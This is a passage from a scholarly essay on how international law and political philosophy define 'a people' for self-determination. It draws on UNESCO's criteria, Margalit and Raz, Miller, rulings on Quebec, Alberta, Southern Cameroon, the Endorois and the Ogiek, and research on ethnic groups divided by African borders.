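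Pentassuglia (2023), in *Conceptualizing National Identity in Self-Determination Practice*, links this disagreement to two ideas of the nation. The civic idea stresses what the inhabitants of a territory choose, while the cultural idea stresses traits that they mostly did not choose. The lawyer Robert Redslob, whom Pentassuglia cites, warned in the early 1930s that a vote without regard to history and language captures only a passing mood. He also thought that an approach based purely on objective traits usually served as a cover for imperial expansion. In 1938 Germany annexed the Sudetenland, citing the nationality of the German speakers who lived there.

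An ethnocultural definition seems to need both shared features and a will to belong to the people. If the will were enough, a political party or a group of aggrieved taxpayers could be a people. A foreign government could use shared features alone to announce that a population belonged to its people and claim the land on their behalf. But most Sudeten Germans in 1938 did want to join Germany, so even the two conditions together do not prevent abuse.

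The 1990 description also has a gap that its critics have mostly overlooked. It requires members to have features in common, but not features that distinguish them from anyone else. The people of Mayotte share a history, a religion, a territory and an economy, and they clearly want to be separate from the other Comorians, who have much the same culture. On a literal reading they could be a people, and so could the inhabitants of many towns. The experts surely meant features that set a group apart, a condition that Cristescu and the Permanent Court both included by requiring characteristics of the group's "own".

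### Kurds, Swiss, Roma and Canadians

The table applies the 1990 description to four groups. Some entries are debatable, particularly those on culture, because the experts did not say how homogeneous a culture has to be.

| Condition | Kurds | Swiss | Roma | Canadians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Historical tradition | Yes, though under several empires and states | Yes | Partly: common origins and persecution, but different histories in each country | Partly: Indigenous, French and British histories differ |
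| Racial or ethnic identity | Yes | No | Yes, with many subgroups | No |
| Homogeneous culture | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Language | Partly: the main varieties differ considerably | No: four national languages | Partly: many do not speak Romani | No: two official languages and many Indigenous ones |
| Religion or ideology | Mostly Sunni Muslim, with Alevi, Yazidi and other minorities | No common religion, but arguably common political ideals | No | No common religion, but arguably common political ideals |
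| Territory | Yes, across four states | Yes | No | Yes |
| Economic life | No: several national economies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Will or consciousness | Widespread | Yes | Uneven | Widespread, but many Québécois and Indigenous people see themselves as separate peoples |
| Institutions | A regional government in Iraq, but none for all Kurds | A state | Associations with little authority | A state |

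All four groups are peoples if a few features are enough, but none is if all seven are required. "Some or all" allows any threshold between these extremes, and if one feature is enough, 127 combinations would qualify. The experts set no minimum number and did not rank the features, so it is unclear whether a shared language counts for more than a shared economy.

The Kurds are the easiest case. The experts listed "the Kurdish people" among the examples participants had mentioned most often, so they evidently did not think that having religious minorities or different dialects disqualified a group. The description does not determine whether the Kurds are entitled to one state, self-government in each of four states, or something less.

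The Swiss and the Canadians share little in language, religion or descent, but they do share a territory, an economy and institutions, as one would expect of the population of a state. The description is therefore broader than the ethnocultural definition and also covers many territorial peoples. Barten mentions Canada, the United States and Australia as places where "people" has a civic, almost territorial meaning, and doubts that anyone can call this usage wrong.

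Canada also contains groups that fit the description at least as well as Canadians do. In 2006 its House of Commons recognised that the Québécois "form a nation within a united Canada". If both Canadians and Québécois are peoples, a list of features cannot settle which of them decides when they disagree about Quebec's status. The Swiss have largely avoided this problem because French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss rarely claim to be separate peoples.

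The Roma lack a territory, which Cristescu's second element would require but the 1990 description does not. An international Romani congress in Prague in 2000 proclaimed a nation that did not seek a state. UNESCO's experts suggested that different groups may be peoples for different purposes of international law, depending on what each right protects. The Roma could be a people for the right to exist, which the experts traced to the Genocide Convention, and perhaps for rights to a cultural identity. A right to decide the status of a territory would have nothing to apply to. This approach seems more sensible than one test for every right, but it gives up the idea that all peoples have the same rights.

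### Minorities that meet the same test

Jane Wright criticized the list in 1999, in a passage that Barten quotes, because she found it hard to think of a minority that would not meet most of the criteria. Capotorti's definition of a minority was already close to the ethnocultural definition of a people, and a list this broad removes most of the remaining difference.

Wright's objection shows that the description fails as a test, but not that cultural peoples don't exist. A defender could reply that the overlap between minorities and peoples does no harm, because whether a group is a minority depends on the state it lives in, whereas its culture does not. UNESCO's experts pointed out that borders can leave a people scattered across several neighbouring states as a minority in each. The Kurds are a minority in Turkey and in Iran, which hardly shows that they are not a people. But the law gives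 minorities and peoples different rights, so governments still need a way to decide which minorities are also peoples, and the description doesn't provide one.

In 1998, when Asian governments were disputing whether "indigenous peoples" applied to groups in their countries, Benedict Kingsbury proposed a "constructivist" approach to such terms, in which their meaning develops as groups make claims and institutions respond. Kingsbury contrasted this with the "positivist" approach of looking for a fixed definition and deriving a group's rights from it. The constructivist approach still has a few requirements, such as self-identification and a long connection with a region. Other features strengthen a claim but are not essential.

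Kingsbury's approach describes how the law has developed better than any of the lists do. It would also keep the Roma or the Kurds from being excluded for failing a single criterion. But the practice that shapes the term is largely that of states, which are parties to the dispute. As with the constitutive approach, a group that wants to know its rights in advance gets little help, and practice may have gone against a group with little support from governments. A flexible term is more acceptable for a right to schools in one's own language than for a right to secede, because the consequences of secession are harder to reverse.

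### Margalit and Raz's argument

Margalit and Raz (1990), in *National Self-Determination*, avoided the problem of defining a people. They asked which groups could benefit from self-government in a way that would justify a right to it, and left open whether those groups would turn out to be peoples. By comparing nations with groups that obviously lack such a right, such as readers of fiction or supporters of Tottenham Football Club, they arrived at six features:

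1. The group has a common culture that covers many important areas of life, such as work, family, customs and the arts.
2. People who grow up in the group acquire this culture, which shapes their tastes and the options open to them.
3. Membership depends partly on recognition by other members.
4. Membership is an important part of how people see themselves and how others see them.
5. People belong because of who they are, and do not have to achieve anything to be accepted.
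6. The group is too large for all its members to know one another.

Margalit and Raz called a group with these six features an encompassing group. Nations usually qualify, and so do some tribes, religions, racial groups and social classes. Margalit and Raz admitted that classes clearly have no right to self-determination, so the six features cannot be sufficient for that right. Unlike the 1990 description, their list does not include a territory or a will to be a people.

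Their moral argument can be set out in five steps:

1. People live well by succeeding in worthwhile goals and relationships, and almost all of these come from a culture.
2. If a group's culture decays or others persecute it, its members therefore have fewer and worse opportunities.
3. People's self-respect depends partly on whether others respect the group they identify with.
4. Under some conditions, a group needs to govern itself to protect its culture and standing, or will at least protect them better if it does.
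5. Under those conditions, and if the costs to members and outsiders are not too high, the group has a good case for deciding whether its territory should govern itself.

The argument values groups only for what they do for individuals, so size matters because a larger group usually affects more lives. The fourth step is a factual claim that is true of some groups but not others. A history of persecution often supports this claim but is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a majority can ruin a minority's culture through indifference, and independence can leave a persecuted group poorer and no safer.

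Margalit and Raz add that the group should be a substantial majority in the territory and that the new state should be likely to respect the basic rights of all its inhabitants. These conditions make the right they defend narrower than the one the covenants give to "all peoples", and much narrower than many nationalists would like.

### Miller's case for nations

In *On Nationality* (1995), the political philosopher David Miller describes a nation as a group whose members believe that they belong together, share a history, act together politically, have a homeland and differ from others in their public culture. In a later passage that Pentassuglia quotes, Miller writes that a nation "has, or is believed to have, distinctive cultural traits". By adding "or is believed to have", he concedes that some of what unites a nation may be myth.

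Miller argues that fellow nationals owe one another more than they owe to strangers. A state that covers the whole nation can turn these loose obligations into pensions, schools and health care. It can also protect the national culture and allow people who already think of themselves as a community to control their future together. Miller also thinks that democracy and redistribution require trust, and that people are more likely to trust those who share their nationality.

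Unlike Margalit and Raz's argument, this one explains why a cultural group might need its own political institutions even if nobody is mistreating it. But Miller distinguishes nations from ethnic groups, which need not have any political ambitions, so the northerners in the invented colony would not become a nation merely by speaking the northern language.

### People who belong to several groups

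The premise that well-being depends on culture is hard to deny, but critics object to the assumption that each person needs one particular culture. Jeremy Waldron argued in 1992 that people need cultural materials, such as stories and roles, but can take them from many sources. An engineer in the colony's capital might have a mother from the coast and a father from the north, work in English and practise a religion from abroad. The decline of northern customs would not deprive that person of a meaningful life.

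Margalit and Raz can partly reply that they never claimed a person has only one encompassing group. They accept that many people belong to several, and that migrants can acquire a new culture, though slowly and painfully. Their premises also need to be true only of many members, not all. Many people who could learn another language and way of life would still suffer badly if they had to.

Defining a people by shared culture causes problems when a person belongs to two cultures, because that person's village can't normally belong to two sovereign states. If only members of one culture may decide a region's future, officials have to decide whether anyone who belongs to both cultures qualifies. The UN's attempt to register voters for a referendum in Western Sahara shows how slow and contentious this can be. Letting all residents of the region vote, whatever their culture, would avoid the problem,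 but territory would then define the electorate.

Margalit and Raz observe that self-determination affects the residents of a territory most directly, and that residents therefore seem intuitively to be the right people to hold it. The difficulty is deciding which territory. Culture can help because it gives a reason to consider the north separately without relying on an old administrative line.

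### Leaders and dissenters

An encompassing group needs somebody to speak for it. The clearest official complaint about this came from the United States, which left UNESCO at the end of 1984. In a review from that year, which UNESCO's experts quote, the State Department claimed that collective rights tended to strengthen undemocratic states at the expense of individuals.

The experts replied that peoples' rights are not the rights of states and may not override individual human rights. They also considered freedom of expression and other individual rights necessary for self-determination. This is a good reply to the claim that peoples' rights justify dictatorship, but it is less helpful to a dissenter in a cultural group whose elders control marriage or land, because the pressure may come from relatives and neighbours rather than the law.

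The experts recognised part of this problem. They noted that ways of representing a state are well known but ways of representing a people are poorly documented, and they called for research on democracy within peoples. A colony or province can at least hold an election using a list of resident voters, but a culture has no such list, so the people who claim to represent it may have appointed themselves.

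Leaders can also abuse the second step of Margalit and Raz's argument. When young people stop following old customs, they may see progress where a conservative sees decay. Margalit and Raz need not side with the conservative, because they separate the interests of a group from those of its members. A culture can flourish without improving anyone's life, and they give such success no moral weight. They add that the case for protecting a group weakens, and may disappear, if its culture rests on exploiting members or outsiders.

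These limits are strong enough in theory, but in practice a court or foreign government would have to judge which customs are exploitative, and outsiders have often judged other people's customs badly. Under the territorial definition, too, the rulers of a state can oppress people in the name of the nation. Any people therefore needs elections and individual rights, though a people defined by culture may find these harder to establish.

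### Neighbours of another descent

Groups that base membership on birth exclude some of the people who live among them. On the strictest view, a family of coastal descent that has lived in the north for a century is not part of the northern people, even if its children speak only the northern language. The territorial definition has the clear advantage of counting everyone who lives in the territory.

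Definitions of a people differ importantly in whether they use descent or culture. The Permanent Court included race in its definition, and the 1990 list includes racial or ethnic identity as one of seven features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* leaves open whether membership in a nation is voluntary. Margalit and Raz say that people cannot simply choose to belong but may come to belong by adopting the group's culture. Miller goes further, treating a public culture that immigrants can learn as more important than ancestry.

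This still leaves the third of Margalit and Raz's six features, recognition by other members. A newcomer may learn the language perfectly and still find that the neighbours will not accept an outsider. Margalit and Raz write that people who absorb a group's culture but are refused full membership have their chances of a rewarding life "seriously damaged". That is a reason for groups to be more open, but giving such groups political power also makes rejection more harmful, because the outsider may then lose a vote as well as a social life.

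The defenders' best answer is to separate the reason for self-government from membership in the resulting state. The north may have its own parliament because of its culture, but everyone who lives there can vote for it. Margalit and Raz's requirement that all inhabitants' rights be respected fits this answer. It protects the coastal family fairly well, although the family would still live in a state that exists to preserve someone else's culture.

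Governments have also tried to make populations fit states by moving people. The convention that led to the 1930 opinion recognized distinct communities and helped their members leave for the country of their kin. It encouraged as many as possible to go, in order to reduce irredentist agitation, meaning campaigns to take over land where one's kin lived. Emigration was supposed to be voluntary, but the convention also covered refugees who had already fled war and violence. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a community dissolved when so many members had left that it could no longer fulfil its purpose.

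### Incentives to invent or harden identities

If cultural groups have a right to territory, ambitious politicians have an incentive to claim that their voters are a cultural group. Cristescu feared that any group might come to believe it had an absolute right to its own state, and that foreign powers might use peoples against their real interests. These concerns are practical in Ethiopia, where the constitution gives ethnic groups a right to secede.

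Identities can also become fixed without anyone inventing them. Bulgaria's lawyers reminded the Permanent Court that until 1870 all Orthodox Christians in the Ottoman Empire, including Bulgarians and Serbs, had come under the Greek Patriarch and been called "Greeks". That year the Sultan allowed a separate Bulgarian church, and many villages in Macedonia then had to choose between the two churches. By 1930 both governments had a financial interest in how the commission classified a village church. Greece argued that if nobody could trace the owners of a dissolved community's property, its value should go to the state of the same race, while Bulgaria wanted any surplus to go to the state where the property lay.

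Defenders can answer that a recent identity may matter to people as much as an ancient one. Margalit and Raz hold that, up to a point, feelings of humiliation or alienation affect well-being whether or not they are justified. A Macedonian farmer who felt Bulgarian in 1910 would have felt just as Bulgarian after learning that a grandfather had counted as Greek.

The answer is right about the farmer but does not remove the incentive. If feeling threatened strengthens a group's claim, its leaders gain by making members feel threatened. Margalit and Raz see some of this danger and would rely on independent observers to judge whether persecution is likely. They also suggest correcting mistaken perceptions before changing borders. Territorial rules also create incentives for abuse, such as moving settlers in or detaching an island before independence, so the comparison depends on which abuses are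 more common and more harmful.

### From a valuable culture to political power

Margalit and Raz's argument depends mostly on its last two steps, which they deliberately keep modest. They reject a more ambitious argument that self-government is valuable in itself because people need to express their group membership in politics. They accept that people should be able to express their identity publicly and fight politically for their group's interests, but argue that people can do both in a state they share with other groups, so the need for expression does not require a state for each group.

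Most cultural claims therefore fall short of independence. Under Margalit and Raz's argument, northerners have little reason to leave if the new state pays for their schools, lets them use their language in court and treats them with respect, but they have a strong reason if the government bans their language and nobody can persuade it to stop. On this view, a group must be an encompassing group to make the claim, but whether the claim succeeds often depends on how others treat the group. Some courts and commissions have reached a similar result by granting groups inside states a right to internal self-determination.

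Miller would give more weight to a nation's wish to govern itself, because he links national identity to trust and redistribution. Switzerland and Canada pose a problem for a cultural version of this argument because both redistribute money among speakers of different languages. Miller can reply that the Swiss share a national identity as well as having separate linguistic ones. That is plausible, but it means that a nation may contain several encompassing groups and that shared institutions can help create a nation. Pentassuglia, citing Miller, notes that a national identity can develop within a state that did not begin as a cultural community.

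Miller's argument can then support the populations of states that colonial governments put together. If the Mossi and the other groups of Burkina Faso now trust one another and think of themselves as one political community, they may be a nation in Miller's sense, even though France drew the country's borders for its own convenience.

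## Peoples within existing states before courts and commissions

Margalit and Raz would give most cultural groups something short of their own state, and judges have moved in the same direction since the 1990s. Most of the cases come from Africa, where a regional treaty, the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights (1981), lists peoples' rights separately from individual rights. Articles 19 to 24 cover equality between peoples, self-determination, natural resources, development, peace and the environment. The Charter does not define "a people", and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the expert body that hears complaints under the treaty, says the drafters left the definition out on purpose.

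### Katanga

In 1992 Gerard Moke, president of the Katangese Peoples' Congress, asked the Commission to recognise the independence of Katanga, a mining province of Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo). He alleged only a violation of the right to self-determination in Article 20.

The Commission rejected the claim in *Katangese Peoples' Congress v. Zaire* (1995) without settling whether the Katangese were a people. It considered it immaterial whether they were one ethnic group or several. It listed several ways to exercise self-determination, including independence, federalism and local government, but said that it had to uphold Zaire's territorial integrity. Nobody had shown human rights violations grave enough to call that integrity into question, or shown that the Katangese had no part in government, so the Commission concluded that Katanga had to choose a form of self-determination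 that kept Zaire intact.

The decision suggests that part of a state's population can be a people, because Katanga could hardly have a duty to exercise some form of self-determination unless its inhabitants had a right to it. It also implies that worse treatment might have changed the outcome. The finding on government is odd, because Mobutu Sese Seko had ruled the country as a dictator since 1965, but Moke had offered no evidence on that point.

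### Quebec and Alberta

Quebec's voters narrowly rejected sovereignty in 1995. The federal government then asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether international law would let Quebec secede without the rest of the country's agreement. Quebec's government refused to take part, so the court appointed a lawyer to argue its side.

In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a group can be a people even if it makes up only part of a state's population. The court noted that international texts use "people" alongside "nation" and "state", which suggests that the words mean different things. It also argued that if only the whole population of a state could be a people, the right to self-determination would largely duplicate the protection of the state's territory and would remedy very little. That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a whole population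 can also invoke self-determination against its own government, for example under minority rule, where territorial integrity doesn't help it.

The Supreme Court of Canada accepted that much of Quebec's population shared a language and culture. It did not decide whether a Quebec people existed, whether such a people included everyone in the province, or what position Quebec's aboriginal peoples held, because it thought the answers would make no difference. A people normally exercises self-determination inside its state. It may claim independence if it is under colonial rule or foreign domination, and possibly if the state completely blocks it from governing itself internally. Quebecers were far from being blocked in this way, since the prime minister of Canada had been a Quebecer for almost 40 of the previous 50 years. Under Canada's constitution, however, a clear vote for independence would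 oblige the other Canadian governments to negotiate.

The question about aboriginal peoples arose again when Albertan separatists petitioned for a referendum. In *Chief Electoral Officer of Alberta v Sylvestre*, decided in December 2025, Justice Colin Feasby found that the proposed vote contravened the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and the treaties between Canada and First Nations. In May 2026 another judge set aside the approval of a nearly identical proposal, partly because the First Nations were owed consultation, according to Fasken's *Secession referendum halted* (2026). The other grounds were that the province's chief electoral officer had misapplied an Alberta statute and, despite Feasby's ruling, had not rejected the petition (Bankes 2026).

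OKT Law (2025) reports that Feasby gave treaty boundaries constitutional status alongside provincial ones. He also accepted that an international border would impede the free movement essential to the promise of Treaty 8 (1899). Under uti possidetis, only the provincial boundary would count.

As these lawyers describe them, neither ruling depended on who is a people. In January 2026, the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, a First Nation, did raise the question in its *Statement of Claim* (2026), which asserts that the people who came to settle in Alberta are not a people under international law. This is one party's pleading. The issue became less urgent in October, when about 75% of voters chose to stay in Canada, according to preliminary results in BNN Bloomberg's *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation* (2026).

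### Southern Cameroon

The southern part of the British Cameroons voted in 1961 to join the Republic of Cameroon. In 2003 fourteen members of two independence organisations complained to the African Commission that Cameroon had annexed the territory and had since marginalised its English-speaking inhabitants. They called Southern Cameroonians a separate people because British rule had left them the English language, the common law and different schools.

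Cameroon replied with an ethnocultural argument. It said that these differences came only from British administration and that the territory's north and south belonged to different cultural areas. It concluded that no "ethno-anthropological argument" could show that a Southern Cameroonian people existed. This position was awkward for Cameroon because its own borders also came from colonial powers.

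The Commission disagreed in *Communication 266-03 Kevin Mgwanga Gunme et al v Cameroon* (2009). It used UNESCO's 1990 description as a non-binding guide and found that Southern Cameroonians shared a history, a linguistic tradition, a territory and a political outlook. It gave more weight to their self-identification as a people, which others could recognise but not deny. It reasoned that ancestry could not be the only test because the Charter also protects people in Africa whose ancestors came from elsewhere.

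The case fits neither definition neatly. Southern Cameroonians belong to many ethnic groups, and a colonial border made them a unit. But by 2009 they had not had their own government for decades, and the Commission relied on language, history and self-identification. They had begun as a territorial people and had apparently acquired enough of a common identity to remain a people after their territory lost its separate status.

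The finding did not give them independence. The Commission said that it could not "envisage, condone or encourage secession", and it made its earlier test stricter. The 1995 decision had mentioned grave violations and exclusion from government without saying whether either alone would be enough. In 2009 the Commission required grave violations "coupled with" exclusion. It found that Cameroon had violated several rights, including those to liberty, a fair trial and equality between peoples, but Southern Cameroonians had representatives in the National Assembly.

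The Commission recommended that Cameroon end discrimination against the English-speaking provinces, stop moving accused people from there to French-speaking provinces for trial, distribute national projects fairly and compensate companies that banks had treated unfairly. It also recommended that Cameroon negotiate with the two independence organisations, and that the organisations become political parties and give up secession. A war between separatists and the Cameroonian army began in 2017.

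The decision at least avoids the mistake the Badinter Commission made over the Serbs of Croatia and Bosnia. The African Commission first asked whether the group was a people, then whether the border could change, and gave different answers to the two questions.

### The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples

The General Assembly adopted the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in September 2007 by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Article 3 repeats the sentence on self-determination from the human rights covenants but replaces "all peoples" with "indigenous peoples". A group can therefore hold the right without having had a colonial border of its own. The declaration does not define "indigenous", but the usual working definitions refer to descent from, or continuity with, societies that existed before conquest or colonisation, and to institutions or a culture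 that the group has kept.

Under Article 4, self-determination includes autonomy or self-government in "internal and local affairs". Article 36 allows peoples divided by international borders, such as the Sámi of northern Europe, to maintain contacts and cooperate across those borders, but not to move the borders.

Article 46 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples prohibits reading the declaration as authorising or encouraging any action that would dismember an independent state or impair its political unity. States added this wording in the last months of negotiation, after African governments had delayed the vote in 2006, partly because they worried about secession. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States cast the only four votes against the declaration, and all of them later endorsed it.

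Article 46 of the declaration protects the territorial integrity of states regardless of how they treat their peoples. Read alone, it would give an indigenous people no right to secede even from a state that was killing its members. Under the preamble, however, nobody may use the declaration to deny a people the self-determination it has under international law. If general international law lets oppressed peoples secede, indigenous peoples keep that right too.

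### The Endorois and the Ogiek

From 1973 Kenya removed the Endorois, a community of cattle herders, from their land around Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve. Two human rights organisations brought a complaint on the community's behalf. According to the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights' (2009) summary of the complaint, at least 400 families had to leave, and 170 of them received about £30 each in 1986. Kenya replied that the Endorois were not distinct from the Tugen or the larger Kalenjin group, and that their inclusion in modern society had made them harder to tell apart.

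The Commission decided the case in November 2009, and the African Union adopted the decision in February 2010. In the passages on peoplehood, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (2010) again used the UNESCO features, now calling them an emerging consensus, and stressed the community's tie to its land and its self-identification. It also relied on an Inter-American ruling about the Saramaka of Suriname, descendants of Africans whom Europeans had brought there as slaves. Evidently a group can have such a tie to land without being its first inhabitants.

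The Commission concluded that the Endorois were both an indigenous community and a people, and that some members' modern way of life did not change this. The Endorois, not the state, were to decide under their own customs who could claim communal rights. This stops the government from choosing the members, but dissenters have to rely on customs they may disagree with.

Claridge explains in *Landmark ruling provides major victory to Kenya's indigenous Endorois* that the Commission found the expulsion illegal. The Commission recommended that Kenya return the land, let the community use the lake for grazing and ceremonies, and pay compensation and a share of the reserve's income. These remedies were much more valuable to the Endorois than the word "people" alone, and none required a new border.

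Kenya had also evicted the Ogiek, hunter-gatherers from the Mau Forest. The Commission took their case to the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, whose judgments, unlike the Commission's recommendations, are binding. Kenya argued that the Ogiek had taken up farming and built permanent houses, and were no longer a distinct group. In its May 2017 judgment, the Court answered that a culture does not have to stay the same, and that Kenya had caused some of the changes by keeping the Ogiek out of the forest.

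The Court then held that "peoples" in the Charter can include ethnic groups within a state, provided the groups do not challenge the state's sovereignty and territorial integrity without its consent. It reasoned that states could hardly have meant to give such groups the right in Article 20 automatically, because that would amount to a right to secede, and cited the OAU's 1964 resolution on borders in support. But it saw nothing to prevent ethnic groups from having the other rights of peoples. The Court found that Kenya had violated the Ogiek's rights to natural resources and development, among others, and ordered it to remedy the violations.

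The proviso about territory makes more sense as a limit on a people's rights than as part of the definition. The Ogiek would presumably not stop being a people if some of them began to campaign for independence. The Court also equated self-determination with secession, although the Commission had accepted federalism and self-government as ways of exercising it. Salomon, in *Self-determination in the Case Law of the African Commission*, criticises the same equation in European debates for reducing self-determination to a question of territory. Roesch (2017) calls the Court's position on indigenous rights "neither fish nor fowl". The 2017 judgment left it unclear whether the Ogiek have a right to internal self-determination under the Charter.

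In 2022 the Court ordered Kenya to pay the Ogiek 157.85 million shillings and give them title to their ancestral land. Kenya's Treasury has since drafted rules for managing the money (Sayagie, *Treasury opens public participation on Sh157.85m Ogiek compensation fund*). But in September 2026 the Ogiek Peoples’ Development Program, Land is Life and MADRE told a UN committee that Kenya had still not fully implemented the judgments and that evictions continued (*Joint Submission to the Committee on the Elimination of Discrimination against Women*).

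### Whether oppression permits secession

The Katanga, Quebec and Southern Cameroon decisions all allowed for the possibility that a people might leave a state that treated it badly enough. Lawyers call this remedial secession, and philosophers such as Allen Buchanan defend a moral version of it. The legal claim rests mainly on the safeguard clause of Resolution 2625, the 1970 declaration on friendly relations. The reasoning goes as follows:

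1. The clause says that nothing in the declaration's passages on self-determination authorises or encourages the break-up of certain states.
2. These are states that respect the equal rights and self-determination of peoples and therefore have a government representing "the whole people belonging to the territory".
3. A state that shuts one of its peoples out of government does not meet this condition, so the clause does not protect it.
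4. A people that cannot exercise self-determination inside such a state may, as a last resort, exercise it by leaving.

The fourth step does not follow from the third. If the clause does not protect an oppressive state, the declaration does not rule out its break-up, but a right to secede would still need some other source. The clause also refers to one "whole people". South Africa under apartheid violated the condition, but the General Assembly wanted majority rule for the whole country. When the South African government declared some black "homelands" independent, the Assembly rejected their independence as part of apartheid.

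The Canadian judges said it was unclear whether remedial secession was established law, and that Quebec would not qualify anyway. In their summary, however, they listed denial of "meaningful access to government" beside colonial rule and foreign occupation, with only the words "at best" to indicate their doubt.

Supporters often cite Bangladesh, which broke away from Pakistan in 1971 after the Pakistani army killed a very large number of Bengalis. But India's army decided the war, and the UN admitted Bangladesh only in 1974, after Pakistan recognised it.

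In its Kosovo opinion of July 2010, the International Court of Justice found by ten votes to four that Kosovo's declaration of independence did not violate international law, which contains no general ban on declaring independence. Several governments had relied in their arguments on the severe repression of Kosovo's Albanians under Serbia in the 1990s. But the General Assembly had asked only whether the declaration accorded with international law, so the judges did not decide whether part of a state's population may separate from it outside the colonial context, whether oppression creates such a right, or whether Kosovo had suffered enough to qualify. They also left open whether Kosovo was a state and whether its inhabitants were a people.

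Torroja Mateu (2022), in *Self-determination and Access to Independence under Current International Law*, argues that states never agreed to remedial secession. On this account, states make international law, so its content depends on what they agreed in the 1960s and 1970s, not on what scholars have proposed since. In Torroja Mateu's reading, states gave colonial and occupied peoples a right to restore their sovereignty over their own territory, which is different from secession. They gave the whole population of an independent state the right to decide the status of its territory without discrimination. Because this right belongs to the whole population, Torroja Mateu argues, it implicitly rules out secession by a part, even if that part is oppressed. Torroja Mateu thinks that the Quebec reference encouraged the contrary view and that the Kosovo opinion wrongly suggested that the law is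 neutral about secession.

States openly disagreed in the Kosovo proceedings about whether there is a right to secede. This is a strong argument against such a right, which could not have become customary law without broad agreement among states. Cameroon did tell the African Commission that a claim by Southern Cameroonians "would be understandable" if there were massive violations and political exclusion, but it was applying the Commission's own test and denied both.

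Torroja Mateu also claims that states tacitly agreed to limit secession, but this is harder to accept. If Kilian is right that states accepted self-determination because it was vague, they may never have agreed on this point. An oppressed people therefore has no established legal right to secede, but it is doubtful that the law forbids it to try.

### One definition or two

The table compares the five decisions.

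| Case | Who brought it | Test for a people | Finding | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Katanga (1995) | A separatist organisation | None | Not decided | Claim rejected |
| Quebec (1998) | Canada's federal government | Language and culture mentioned, but no full test | Not decided | No right to secede under international law |
| Southern Cameroon (2009) | Fourteen members of independence organisations | UNESCO's features and self-identification | A people | Equal treatment and negotiations, but no secession |
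| Endorois (2010) | Two human rights organisations | UNESCO's features, tie to land and self-identification | A people | Return of land, access and compensation |
| Ogiek (2017) | The African Commission | Ethnic group or community that does not challenge the state's territory | A people for some rights | Order to remedy violations, later compensation and land titles |

Tribunals have become more willing to call groups within a state peoples, but none of these groups has obtained a right to independence.

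One reading is that the law now defines "a people" differently for two sets of rights. For independence, a people is the population of a colony or a whole state, while for land, resources, culture and development it can also be an ethnic group. The Ogiek judgment comes close to this view. Léopold Senghor, Senegal's first president, also told the experts who drafted the Charter that "peoples' rights" were meant to emphasise economic, social and cultural rights, which fits this reading. The practical advantage is that a government can recognise a people without risking its borders, and a community can seek the return of its forest without having to show that it deserves a state.

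The objection to reading "peoples" differently in different articles of the African Charter is that it makes the word ambiguous within a single treaty. Articles 20, 21 and 22 all grant rights to "all peoples", and lawyers normally assume that a term keeps its meaning from one article to the next. *The Jurisprudence of the African Commission* lists five situations that "peoples" in the Charter could refer to. Ndahinda compares the Endorois and Southern Cameroon decisions and finds the Commission's interpretation of peoples' rights inconsistent and unclear. A group recognised as a people cannot tell from the word alone which rights it has, and a government can accept that the group is a people while denying that it is the kind of people entitled to the right it claims.

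The ambiguity disappears if "a people" has one broad definition and a people's rights depend on its circumstances. Everyone has a right of self-defence, but only a person under attack may use force. Similarly, every people could have a right to self-determination, but only those under colonial rule or foreign domination could use it to become independent. This describes the Quebec and Southern Cameroon decisions, though not the Ogiek judgment, better than two definitions do, because both decisions treated self-determination as something a people can exercise inside a state.

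But when a small people lives inside a larger one, a single definition of "a people" does not determine which of them decides. In the invented colony, the northerners would probably count as a people after independence. They could demand fair treatment and a share of national investment, and perhaps, if they were indigenous, control over their ancestral land. If they asked for their own parliament, the wishes of voters on the coast and in the hills would also count, because the Commission held in the Southern Cameroon decision that federalism and self-government must take into account the will of "the entire population".

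## What happens when borders follow or ignore ethnic groups

Governments mostly refuse to let groups inside their states secede because they expect redrawn borders to cause war. The OAU's 1964 pledge and the 1986 judgment on Burkina Faso and Mali both reflected that fear. Supporters of the ethnocultural definition reply that borders that divide an ethnic group also cause war. Economists and political scientists have spent the past twenty-five years testing both claims.

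### Split groups in Africa

Africa is a good place to test the second claim, because European governments drew many of its borders knowing little about who lived near them. In *The Long-Run Effects of the Scramble for Africa*, Michalopoulos and Papaioannou (2011, revised and published 2016) laid today's borders over a map of ethnic homelands at about the time of colonisation. They counted a group as split if at least a tenth of its homeland lay in a different country from the rest. By this measure, 229 of 825 groups, or 28%, were split. They then compared split and unsplit homelands within the same country, using data on about 65,000 incidents of political violence from 1997 to 2013.

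Split homelands had 57% more incidents than other homelands in the main estimate, although the paper's introduction gives a figure of about 40%. They were also seven or eight percentage points more likely to have any violence. The gap was at least as large among homelands close to a border, which suggests that it isn't just due to other features of border regions, such as distance from the capital.

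Split homelands had more fighting between governments and rebels and more military intervention by neighbouring countries, but no more riots or protests. This may be because members of a split group can flee to relatives across the border, regroup there and obtain weapons, and a hostile neighbour can use them against their own government. Governments were also about seven percentage points more likely to discriminate politically against split groups, perhaps because of these cross-border ties. In Senegal, the homelands of the Diola and the Banyun hold 6% of the population but had 42% of the recorded incidents. A separatist movement there has drawn support from Gambia and Guinea-Bissau.

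The comparison can show cause and effect only if split and unsplit groups were alike before the borders were drawn. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou compared the two sets on soil, malaria, minerals, the slave trade, earlier wars and other factors, and found that they differed only in the size of their homelands and, less clearly, in the presence of lakes. Later research found that many colonial borders followed pre-colonial states, which weakens this case somewhat.

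The coding is also flawed because the 10% rule classes the Ogaden Somalis of Ethiopia as unsplit, although Somalia went to war over their land in 1977. Michalopoulos and Papaioannou acknowledge the problem and argue that such errors are unlikely to be systematic, in which case they would make the estimated effect too small.

In *Artificial States*, Alesina, Easterly and Matuszeski (2006) compared whole countries. They define an artificial state as one whose borders do not match the division of nationalities that the inhabitants want. They measure this by how far borders split groups between adjacent countries and by how straight the land borders are. Countries that score high on these measures do worse economically. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of groups within a country, because whatever produced a country's borders may also have made it poor.

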